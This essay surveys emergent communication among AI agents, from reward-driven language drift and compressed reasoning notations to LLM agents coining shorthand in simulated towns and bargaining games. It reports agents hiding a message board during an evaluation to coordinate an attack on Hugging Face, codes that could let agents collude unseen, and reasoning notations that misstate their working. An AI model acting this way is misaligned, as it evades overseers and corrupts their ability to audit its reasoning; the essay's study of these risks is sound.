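Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to write "I want the balls" as "balls to me to me". If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 1,000 to one. If the strange wording earns one point more and β is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 135 to one. If β is 0.1, the strange wording becomes about 22 times as likely as the ordinary one. The penalty resists drift less as the extra reward for odd wording grows relative to β.

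The penalty also applies to unusual messages that are good English. An agent would receive the same penalty for an honest but shrewd offer that people seldom made in the data as for a garbled sentence with the same original probability. Lu and colleagues mention this approach, citing Havrylov and Titov (2017), but do not include it in their comparisons.

### Grounding words in pictures

Lee and colleagues tried adding two other terms to the first agent's reward. One came from a separate language model, which judged whether a message was probable English. The other came from a model that matched captions to photographs, and rewarded messages that fitted the picture the French caption described. In the table, the language model had learned from Wikipedia articles:

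| Training after imitation | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With the language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

A language model can reward fluent English that has the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that should report two elephants and a lion but instead sends a sentence about democracy. In their experiments, the language model also led the agent to overuse common symbols, especially quotation marks. Adding pictures improved the English further, and the researchers saw no substitutions like "punk" for "child" in agents trained with both the language model and pictures.

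These remedies also improved the German, which Lee and colleagues attribute to narrowing the enormous range of possible messages the agent had to search. But the designers had to find photographs for every caption and train two extra models, and pictures would be little help with a message like "I agree". Training the language model on picture captions instead of Wikipedia raised the best English score to 26.24, close to where it began.

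### Repeated relearning

Lu and colleagues' own method, seeded iterated learning, builds on the earlier iterated learning experiments. It begins with an agent that has already learned English and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher produce messages for many examples, and train the student to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
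4. Let the receiver adjust to the student's messages, then start again.

Limiting imitation is meant to help the student learn the teacher's regular habits without memorising its oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In the translation game, the method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score, a better combination than Lu and colleagues got from mixing in human data.

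The method requires tuning how long the teacher trains on reward before the student imitates it. If the teacher trains for too long, it has already drifted by the time imitation begins, and if it trains too briefly, imitation keeps interrupting progress on the task. Rare words remained a problem, and the method did not improve results on a test that used the English messages to find the matching photograph.

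Relearning also does not remove the cause of drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped relearning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued training on the reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the task score kept improving. The agents had not reached a point where good English was also the best way to earn reward.

### Language models selected for short answers

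Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward for correct answers need not depend on whether people can read that reasoning. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites 2025 work by Tanmay and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers produced compact symbolic reasoning instead of ordinary prose.

Pei and colleagues' own method, Communicative Language Symbolism Routing (CLSR), shows a language model some solved problems and asks it to invent notations that use fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Each notation has its own symbols, grammar and rules. CLSR then tests the notations on other problems and gives the model the shortest correct solutions, and the model revises the notations that produced them. The best notations pass unchanged into the next generation.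 After five generations, the model chooses one or more notations for each new problem. Because CLSR does not retrain the model, it shows which notations do well when only correctness and brevity count, but not how a model's weights would change under the same pressure.

The table compares this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and the last row is for a model of the same size trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1:

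| Model and test | Ordinary reasoning | Invented notations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, professional knowledge | 60.2%, 276 tokens | 60.4%, 96 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, advanced science | 49.1%, 1,085 tokens | 47.7%, 228 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 87.2%, 878 tokens | 86.8%, 257 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B, harder competition mathematics | 46.1%, 4,234 tokens | 43.7%, 2,361 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, harder competition mathematics | 86.2%, 8,190 tokens | 82.5%, 2,979 tokens |

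Pei and colleagues report using three to six times fewer tokens while maintaining accuracy. This holds for several of their results, but on the hardest mathematics the savings were smaller and accuracy fell by two to four points. Their token counts also leave out the description of the notation, typically 500 to 2,000 tokens, which the model has to read first. The savings remained large when they accounted for this, assuming a system could store the description and reuse it.

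The notations look quite unlike the 2017 transcript because the objectives treat message length differently. Facebook's agents and Lee and colleagues' translator were not penalized for extra words, and their messages filled up with repetition. CLSR penalizes every token, and it produces terse lines of labels and formulas. Neither kind of objective rewards messages that people can understand. The summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* for general readers describes notations that models can read "without caring about human readability".

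Models may also have trouble with one another's notations. Qwen3-8B's score in advanced science fell from 47.7% to 42.1% when it used notations that the smaller Qwen3-4B had developed. The smaller model's notations could simply be weaker, but Qwen3-4B also did slightly worse with Qwen3-8B's notations than with its own, which suggests some mismatch between their "dialects". However, Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, did about as well with Qwen3-8B's notations as with ordinary reasoning, using roughly a third of the tokens.

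A notation can be readable without describing how the model reached its answer. One problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a circular table if three of them refuse to sit next to one another. The model's short solution uses familiar mathematical symbols to multiply 7!, 4! and 5. The product is 604,800, but the solution gives the answer as 1,440, which is correct.

Pei and colleagues caution that these solutions may not be faithful explanations and that compact notations could make a model harder for people to audit. They suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation for users. That explanation would be in English, but in this example it could justify 1,440 without revealing that the original working was wrong.

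## How language-model agents form shorthand without retraining

CLSR changed how a language model wrote without retraining it. Groups of language-model agents can similarly develop shorthand while they work together. At each step, the program running an LLM agent gives a large language model its instructions, recent messages and any notes it has saved. This text is called the model's context. The model then replies with a message or an action.

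A sender trained by reinforcement learning picks message m in state s with probability p(m | s; θ), and training changes the parameters θ. For an LLM agent, the probability is p(m | s, c; θ), where the context c changes and θ stays fixed. If an LLM agent playing the sexton writes "one lantern means land" in its notes, it will probably hang one lantern at the next land attack, because that fits the text in its context. Deleting the notes and the conversation removes the convention, whereas a code learned by reinforcement learning would remain in the network's parameters.

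LLM agents also start with a shared language. An LLM agent can propose a convention in one English sentence, whereas the agents playing prisoners in Foerster and colleagues' experiment needed thousands of episodes to learn how to use the light switch.

### What an agent can write down

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects this process in a version of Lewis's signalling game. Eight objects differed in colour, shape and size, with two possible values for each. In each of 200 rounds, a sender and a receiver saw the same four objects, but only the sender knew which one was the target. The sender sent a short string of letters, and the receiver then had to pick the target. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Both agents were then told the right answer. Both ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini.

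The agents could always see their last 20 rounds. The researchers compared five memory designs, using messages of three letters from an alphabet of three, which gives 27 possible messages:

| Memory besides the last 20 rounds | Success, first 50 rounds | Success, last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of codes that have worked, compiled by the program | 72% | 83% |
| None | 40% | 66% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 55% | 65% |
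| Private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 39% | 53% |
| The same list plus a general note | 50% | 46% |

The shared table performed best, but it did much of the agents' work for them. The private lists filled up with outdated and conflicting entries. The general note left room for rules about the code as a whole, but by round 30 it contained only reminders that repeated the instructions.

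Agents with no extra memory reached 66% with a very incomplete code. On average, three quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object, and the receiver used the four candidates to work out which one the sender meant. With this help, even a code with only four messages, each standing for two objects, would succeed about 79% of the time (4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2). In four rounds out of seven, the second object is not among the candidates, so the message identifies the target. In the other three, the receiver has to guess between two.

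The private notebook proved an advantage when the researchers varied the number of possible messages from 4 to 125. Agents without one did best with a moderate number, then got worse as there were more messages than they could track in 20 rounds. Agents with a notebook generally benefited from having more messages than objects. Their most reliable result was an average success rate of 0.867 with 25 possible messages, each made of two letters from an alphabet of five. Results were fragile with eight messages, even though that is in theory the ideal number for eight objects. One likely reason is that a sender who uses two of the eight messages for the same object has too few left for the others.

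Talebirad and colleagues conclude that memory matters more than the number of possible messages. Based on their figures, the form of the messages may matter too. With the same notebook, agents scored 0.867 using 25 two-letter messages but never averaged more than 0.767 over any block of 50 rounds using 27 three-letter ones, though the 0.767 comes from only three runs.

The sender's instructions were to develop consistent codes and to give different objects different messages, an aim the urn learners did not start with. The experiment therefore tests whether LLM agents can settle on a code when asked, but not whether they would start one unprompted.

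### Shorthand under time pressure

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were not told to invent a code. Leaders of the project describe the main task in a Schmidt Sciences post, *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026). A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient and calls an expert doctor. The stranger reports the symptoms and how the patient responds to treatment, and the doctor gives instructions. If they take too long to communicate, the Veyru deteriorates. The agents developed a code under pressure both in this task and in another game, Spot the Differences.

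In an experiment reported in ummid.com's *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), agents began in plain English, but several rounds later they had shortened a full-sentence instruction to "@D8fB". The other agent understood the string and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had no reason to hide them.

Codes developed only when the agents were under pressure to be efficient, could agree on conventions in a "postmortem" between rounds, and ran on the strongest models. The first condition fits Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that neural agents shortened their messages only when longer messages were penalized. The postmortem lets both agents adopt an abbreviation at once, which could happen only by chance in the lantern game. There, a stranger who suddenly abbreviates a symptom risks confusing the doctor and losing the patient,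 so neither agent has much reason to change first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the codes were compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning agents could form new words from existing parts. If H stood for humming and G for green, for instance, the doctor could interpret "HG" the first time the stranger sent it. Neural agents trained from scratch often failed to develop codes like this, but LLM agents have already been trained on a language that works this way.

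That background makes it harder to tell whether the result is a new language or English in code. If symbols such as H for "humming" are only abbreviations, a person with a list of them could turn every message back into English. The list would not be enough if the agents have also developed their own rules for ordering and combining the parts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the codes departed so far from the models' usual English that people could not understand them, but encoded English can also be incomprehensible to someone without the key. Peters and colleagues' broad definition would count both coded English and a new language as emergent languages.

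Newcomers could learn a code without attending the discussions where the agents had agreed on it. They learned by seeing it in use and took an active part in learning it. Even weaker models that could not have invented a code themselves learned this way. The researchers therefore expect such languages to be hard to invent but likely to spread once they exist.

In their post, the project's leaders warn that if agents build such codes in many settings, "it will quickly become difficult to understand what they are doing and why". People might miss signs of collusion or cheating, and could not take over from an agent mid-task. However, the findings suggest two ways to read the codes. A transcript of the postmortems may contain the definitions, and if weaker models can learn a code by observing it, one might be able to translate it for a human supervisor.

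### Ten agents in a simulated town

Emergence World, a platform built by the New York company Emergence, gives agents an environment to live in instead of a short task. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that most tests of LLM agents last minutes or hours, like exams, and are a poor match for systems that may run for weeks or months.

The company's second study, published in September 2026, ran eight worlds in parallel for 16 days. According to Fernández de Lis (2026), in the El País article *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, each world had the same rules, ten agents, more than 34 locations, New York's current weather, access to real news and more than 120 tools. Seven worlds each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The world whose agents ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

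In one world, an agent began to repeat "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Others adopted the phrase, and by the end the agents had used it nearly 5,000 times. If they were all in one world, that is about 30 times per agent per day. The study also documented other phrases whose meanings the researchers could work out:

| Phrase | World | Local meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
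| "Cold read" | Mixed models | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "Name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "Clean null" | GPT | The verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

Each of these meanings is fairly close to what the words suggest in English. Scientists already call a result "null" when a test finds no effect. By contrast, knowing English did not help a reader work out that Lee and colleagues' translation agents used "punk" for "child".

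The researchers could not interpret other phrases, including "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Some of the words in these phrases were still connected to the agents' surroundings. For example, "demurrage" can mean a charge for holding on to money, and the agents earned and spent their own currency.

Fernández de Lis gives these figures for the share of messages that the researchers could not understand:

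| Model | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole study |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole study |

In the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds, the share of messages that the researchers did not understand rose sharply within the first few days. This measure depends partly on how much the researchers knew when they read a message, so a share of 50% does not mean that half the messages are impossible to decode. For example, a reader new to the phrase "clean null" would find it obscure until they saw the table above. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) describes much of the conversation as impenetrable "on first reading", so later readings may go better.

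The figures also don't show whether the agents understood one another, because a language model can reply fluently to a phrase that has no definite meaning. Researchers could test for positive listening, for example by replacing the phrase with a plain English equivalent, or with another phrase, and checking whether the recipient behaves differently.

Popular shorthand isn't necessarily obscure either. SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on a Mistral model, and the all-Mistral world was one of the two easiest to read.

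### "Secret language" or local jargon

The headlines about this study were as dramatic as the 2017 ones about Facebook's negotiators, such as the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017). Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) both used the word "secret". El País also gave the agents a motive, "to shut humans out". But the summary under the Euronews headline describes shorthand and new meanings for words, which made up to half the messages unintelligible to people but not necessarily secret. Fernández de Lis notes that nobody instructed the agents to talk this way, but this doesn't show that they meant to exclude anyone.

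Linguists who read the transcripts saw something closer to slang. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, compared them to *Finnegans Wake* and the work of the Irish novelist Flann O'Brien. In remarks to the Guardian that SmarterArticles quotes, he described a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor", all of which are uses of an existing language.

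Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, summarises a Northeastern University article on linguists' study of the agents and quotes an Anthropic agent's line about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The physicist Andrea Baronchelli explains that agents in one of the worlds called independent reviewers "cold hands". If the phrase has that meaning here, the line describes a paper that went through three independent reviews and became more honest after each one. Knowing that one piece of jargon is enough to make the line understandable, though still odd.

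In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), Baronchelli argues that the study does not show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Baronchelli says some messages were obscure because they were compressed, some because they relied on shared metaphors, and some because they used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, since the line about demurrage is eleven words long. The agents were also not rewarded for inventing expressions and, unlike the GlossoGen agents, had no patient whose survival depended on short messages.

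Baronchelli finds it unsurprising that conventions formed. Agents that meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate can save effort by using a common expression. Baronchelli has studied how such conventions form since the 2000s, first with the naming game and later in groups of people and of LLM agents. Emergence ran each world only once, so the study shows that such phrases can arise but not how often. For the same reason, the differences between the Gemini and Qwen worlds may not reflect stable differences between the models.

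A larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026), has since examined how often coined names spread. It covered 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent who coined it. In the towns and on the social network, short names did better than long ones. Phrases used thousands of times, like "the ledger remembers", are therefore probably rare.

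Most names that spread through a town within hours were for tools and proposals, which fits Baronchelli's view that conventions reduce the need for explanation. Price and colleagues also found that naming surged after agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation. In follow-up experiments, agents coined labels even for objects with no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different labels, as separate groups of simple learners can settle on opposite lantern codes.

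According to Downes's summary, agents used less slang and jargon when a world contained different models. One possible reason is that copies of the same model readily use and understand the same metaphors, while an agent built on another model may need a plainer explanation. If so, mixing models could make conversations easier for people to follow, although agents in the mixed world still produced the phrase "cold read".

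The evidence favours the linguists' description of the Emergence transcripts, but jargon can still be a problem for supervisors. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, points out that observing agents is different from understanding them. A company could keep every message its agents send and still fail to notice what they had agreed to do. GlossoGen's codes are harder to interpret, because a reader who knows English can often guess what a metaphor means but has few clues to the meaning of "@D8fB".

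### Talking without being asked

In these experiments, the designers expected the agents to talk. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another created a hidden message board during an evaluation. They developed shorthand and rules there, which helped some of them organise an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) investigated when agents start talking without being told to. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. In the main comparison, all five had the same functions but weren't told so, and each could test each function only eight times. By pooling their results, they could have up to 40 observations of each function. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.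 Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting zero would score 0.5.

The instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not ask the agents to use it, and did not say who else could read it. The researchers tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Messages per run | Change in average score with the board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | About 35 | +0.104 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 29 | +0.314 |
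| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 28 | +0.113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | About 7 | Little or none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 5 | Little or none |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | Little or none |

Models that did better alone tended to post more, but the number of messages does not explain the gains. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, corresponding to a drop in mean squared error from about 0.59 to 0.06. In the runs the researchers inspected, Argon agents planned together early. One asked the others to "HOLD" their tests until it had screened the inputs, and the group then ran complementary tests. Astra agents began sharing results only after they had used seven of their eight tests, so they could pool their results but had few tests left to plan.

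Most Fable agents found the board empty, solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. When they had 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read any of these posts.

The researchers also varied how many functions the agents shared. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading anything from another agent, whether or not they shared any functions. After reading a message, they posted about 32 more messages if they shared all eight functions and about eight more if they shared none. They apparently kept talking once they found the others' information relevant. With 32 tests per function, the gains from talking largely disappeared, and one Sol agent noted that 32 was "probably enough".

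In a final experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues removed the board and left a note in a shared folder that the instructions did not mention. The note, from a fictitious "Agent 006", asked other agents to share their data there. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. Luna agents wrote none, although 149 of the 150 found the note. Some Fable agents judged the note irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. Without the note, when the folder was empty, no agent of any model tried to communicate.

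Sharing data carried no penalty for these agents and could not lower their scores, so none of them had a reason to withhold it or mislead the others. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the agents never had to decide whom to trust.

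## When agents with conflicting interests have reason to talk

Unlike the agents in Eichhorn and colleagues' experiments, negotiators can lose by sharing what they know, because a partner who learns what they want most may demand more in return. But if neither side reveals anything, they may miss a trade that would have suited both. Decades before anyone trained neural networks to bargain, economists had worked out how much such agents can credibly tell each other.

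### How much a biased sender can say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In it, a sender knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting, but the two prefer slightly different actions.

Suppose the sexton can see how large the British force is. Its size θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the colonists choose a number of defenders a on the same scale. They want to match the attack exactly. The sexton lives next to the landing place and wants a few more defenders than that. The difference is his bias, b:

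Colonists' loss = (a − θ)²

Sexton's loss = (a − θ − b)²

If b is 0.05, the sexton wants 0.55 defenders for an attack of size 0.50. If the colonists believed exact reports, he would report 0.55. Once they learned to subtract 0.05, he would have a reason to add more, so no exact code is stable.

A coarser code can be stable:

| Lanterns | Size of attack | Defenders sent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
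| Two | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Three | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Colonists who know only the range do best by sending the number of defenders at its midpoint. The sexton can no longer exaggerate slightly, because he has to add a whole lantern. For an attack of 0.40, he would like 0.45 defenders. Two lanterns bring 0.30 and three bring 0.73, so the honest signal of two lanterns gets him closer to what he wants. For an attack of 0.47, he would like 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73, so the cut-off falls at 0.47.

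The same condition holds at every cut-off t: the sexton's preferred number, t + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side. It follows that each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, they fill the scale when

Nw + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The lowest range must have some width, so 2bN(N − 1) has to be less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, it is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the sexton can use at most three messages. The table shows how this limit changes with the bias:

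| Bias | Most messages possible | Colonists' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which a single message covers every attack and so carries no information. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias. When the bias is 0.05, a two-lantern code with a cut-off at 0.40 is an equilibrium too. If the two sides could choose a code before the sexton saw the attack, both would choose the three-lantern code, because it gives the colonists the smallest average loss and the sexton's average loss is always theirs plus b². Crawford and Sobel proved, for a broader class of games, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they use the code with the most messages.

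These limits apply to a single message sent over a reliable channel. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe Myerson's example of an unreliable channel that helps. The sender has a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time, and releases it in only one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both players do better than with a reliable channel, over which they could not have communicated at all. Blume and colleagues proved that in the version of the model with squared losses and equally likely states, a little noise can improve the outcome for almost every bias. They also cite Krishna and Morgan's 2004 result that a two-way conversation before the final message can almost always help.

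Agents that learn by reward seem to follow the general pattern. According to *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Condorelli and colleagues found in 2024 that the messages of reinforcement-learning senders became less informative as the senders' bias grew. For agents with no bias, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that learning always leads to highly informative messages, but almost never to perfectly informative ones.

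### Selfish and prosocial bargainers

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks could learn to bargain using symbols with no prior meaning. Two agents had to divide a pool containing zero to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had private values of 0 to 10 points for each kind of item, at least one of them above zero.

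On its turn, an agent could either accept its partner's last proposal, which ended the game and fixed the division, or make its own proposal and send a message of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of 11. Both agents scored 0 if one accepted an impossible proposal, such as one for six cherries when there were only five, or if they ran out of turns.

When every game had a limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. The researchers therefore set each game's limit at random, between four and ten turns. They trained the agents with REINFORCE for 500,000 rounds of 128 games each and repeated the experiment from 20 random starting points.

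In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, in some they could see only the symbols, and in some they could see neither. A hidden proposal still determined the division if the partner accepted it. Selfish agents received only their own points as a reward, and prosocial agents received the sum of both agents' points. The table gives the average total as a share of the best total possible:

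| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. Most of their messages repeated one symbol whatever the items were, and they proposed to take everything for themselves. If one agent takes the whole pool, the pair can expect about 73% of the best possible total, which is close to what these agents scored.

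The agents did much better when they could see each other's proposals, with or without the symbols. When they could, both started with ambitious demands and settled for less. On a scale where 1 is the most an agent could earn, the first agent ended up with an average of 0.24 less than its opening proposal would have given it, and the second with 0.18 less.

For prosocial agents, the symbols raised the score from 0.95 to 0.99, removing most of the remaining shortfall. The gain looks small because silent agents already do well in this game. If an agent asks for every item it values at 5 or more and its partner accepts, the pair can expect about 93% of the best total without exchanging any information.

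Cao and colleagues checked what the messages contained by training a separate network to predict the agents' hidden values from them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

| Agents | First agent's values | Second agent's values |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% |

Of the two prosocial agents, the second reported its values and the first used them to propose a division. In one game, the first agent's messages contained only 3s. It valued the only strawberry at 9 and initially asked for it. The second agent, which valued the strawberry at 10, sent 6 6 6 4 7 4. The first agent then left the strawberry out of its next proposal, which raised their combined total from 72 points to 73.

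A prosocial reward made agents easy to exploit. In another experiment, the researchers trained one agent with a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When that agent was selfish and could identify its partners, it earned 95% to 100% of the maximum available from the prosocial ones. When it could see only proposals and could not identify its partners, it earned 76% to 88%.

Communities also rarely developed a code. Cao and colleagues found informative use of the symbols in only one set-up, where a prosocial agent trained with five prosocial and five selfish partners that it could not identify. Even there, different partners used the symbols in largely unrelated ways. The researchers suspect that agents that could identify the prosocial partners by name learned to rely on the names and ignore the messages.

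### Is cooperation necessary for language?

Cao and colleagues suggested, based on the contrast between selfish and prosocial agents, that "cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". They cite Crawford and Sobel as finding that agents should not be expected to communicate once their interests "diverge by a finite amount".

That claim is stronger than the theorem. A bias of 0.05 is a finite divergence, yet the sexton can still use three messages. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) still describes babbling as the only outcome that classical theory predicts when incentives diverge. Lazaridou and Baroni, one of whom also worked on the negotiation experiment, are more accurate in their survey, which says meaningful communication is "not guaranteed" when incentives are not aligned.

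The theorem also does not directly cover the fruit game, where both agents have private information, they exchange several messages, and no single number measures how far their interests diverge. The selfish agents' success with visible proposals proves that they had something to gain from exchanging information, but not that cheap talk could have conveyed the same information, since proposals were binding and symbols were not.

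Failure to learn a code is also only weak evidence that no stable code exists. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative protocol will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. This does not mean that training will find every informative equilibrium, and the fruit game provides a counterexample. Prosocial agents with both symbols and visible proposals scored 0.92, which was worse than having no channel, although their interests were identical and other agents had reached 0.99 with symbols alone. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which seems to have got stuck on using proposals. Training can also miss a useful code when the agents' interests conflict.

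In the version with exactly ten turns, selfish agents scored 0.74 with symbols and 0.23 with no channel. A pair earns about 0.74 when one agent takes everything, so the symbols need not have carried any information about the agents' values. They may have helped the agents reach a deal before the turns ran out, or the silent agents may have trained badly.

Cao and colleagues thought the result might depend on their agents having no memory of earlier games, and so no way to punish a misleading message later.

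### Communication under partial competition

Three years later, *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) tested the cases between full cooperation and full conflict. The sender and the receiver each had a target on a circle. The sender sent a message, the receiver chose a point, and each agent was rewarded more the closer that point was to its own target. The bias was the angle between the targets, which the researchers could set. At 0° the targets were the same point, and at 180° they were on opposite sides of the circle.

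Agents trained with standard methods learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted. They communicated less as the bias increased, and hardly at all once it reached about 120°.

Agents whose interests partly conflict can still both gain from communicating. Suppose each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its target. A receiver with no information will be 90° away from each target on average. If the sender reveals its target exactly, the receiver can go straight to its own, and the sender's loss equals the bias, which is the angle between the two targets. At a bias of 30°, both agents do much better than they would without communication. At a bias above 90°, the sender would do better by revealing nothing than by revealing its target exactly.

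Communication is more surprising in this game than in Crawford and Sobel's. In the lantern code, each range is wider than the one below it, and the sequence stops at the end of the scale. A circle has no end, so the ranges would have to keep widening all the way round and still return to the width of the first. No informative code can do this, so none is an equilibrium when there is any bias between the targets. The codes that Noukhovitch and colleagues observed were therefore probably still changing, as the sender tried to pull the receiver towards its own target and the receiver learned to correct for it. Messages can carry information while the agents keep adjusting in this way, even if Garrido-Merchán is right that no version of the code will last.

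The paper also distinguishes communication from manipulation, in which a sender changes what the receiver does in a way that benefits only the sender. A measure of listening that records only whether a message has an effect would count manipulation as a success, so in competitive games researchers also need to check how each agent's reward changes.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then tried to reproduce the fruit game experiment. They got a different result for the symbol channel, and the first agent learned to hide its proposals. They concluded that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. After they changed the rule for ending the game, selfish agents did learn to communicate.

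This is good evidence against the claim that agents must be cooperative to develop a code. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that they need some common interests, which fits the theoretical result that cheap talk carries no information in zero-sum games. A prosocial reward can create common interests, but so can changing the rules of the game, without rewarding either agent for the other's points.

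### Negotiators that already share a language

Language models can negotiate without first inventing a code. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied what these models gain from talking when their interests conflict. Two agents bought materials from a common stock, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. Each had three projects that needed particular combinations of materials and were worth different numbers of points. Neither agent could see the other's projects.

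In each of four rounds, both agents could send up to five messages in ordinary English before choosing their purchases simultaneously. If they asked for more of any material than was available, both scored 0 for the round. They were told to maximise their own reward, and their messages did not commit them to a purchase. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and the researchers used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

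To set the level of conflict, the researchers varied how much the agents could earn together, relative to the sum of what each could earn with the whole stock to itself. A ratio of 1 means that both can have their best result, and a ratio of 0.5 means that materials are too scarce for that. The table gives the average joint score as a share of the best possible joint score:

| Ratio | Without talk | With talk |
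|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The sample without talk had only 192 rounds at each ratio, compared with 480 with talk, and each model in it played only against a copy of itself. Rounds within a game are also not independent, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. There is little doubt about its direction, however, because at the lowest ratio the averages for different models and conditions ranged from 12% to 23% without talk and from 49% to 72% with it.

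Most of the gain came from avoiding a result that neither agent wanted. At a ratio of 0.5, the agents stayed within the stock in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% with it. In those rounds, they achieved about 83% of the best joint score without talk and 91% with it. As in the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's, talk can help both sides avoid the worst outcome even if neither is candid about what it wants.

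Cao and colleagues' bargainers first have to establish what symbols such as 6 6 6 4 7 4 mean, and conflict makes that harder. For a language model, a sentence such as "I'll take six units of stone" already has a meaning before the game starts, so the model only has to judge whether it is credible.

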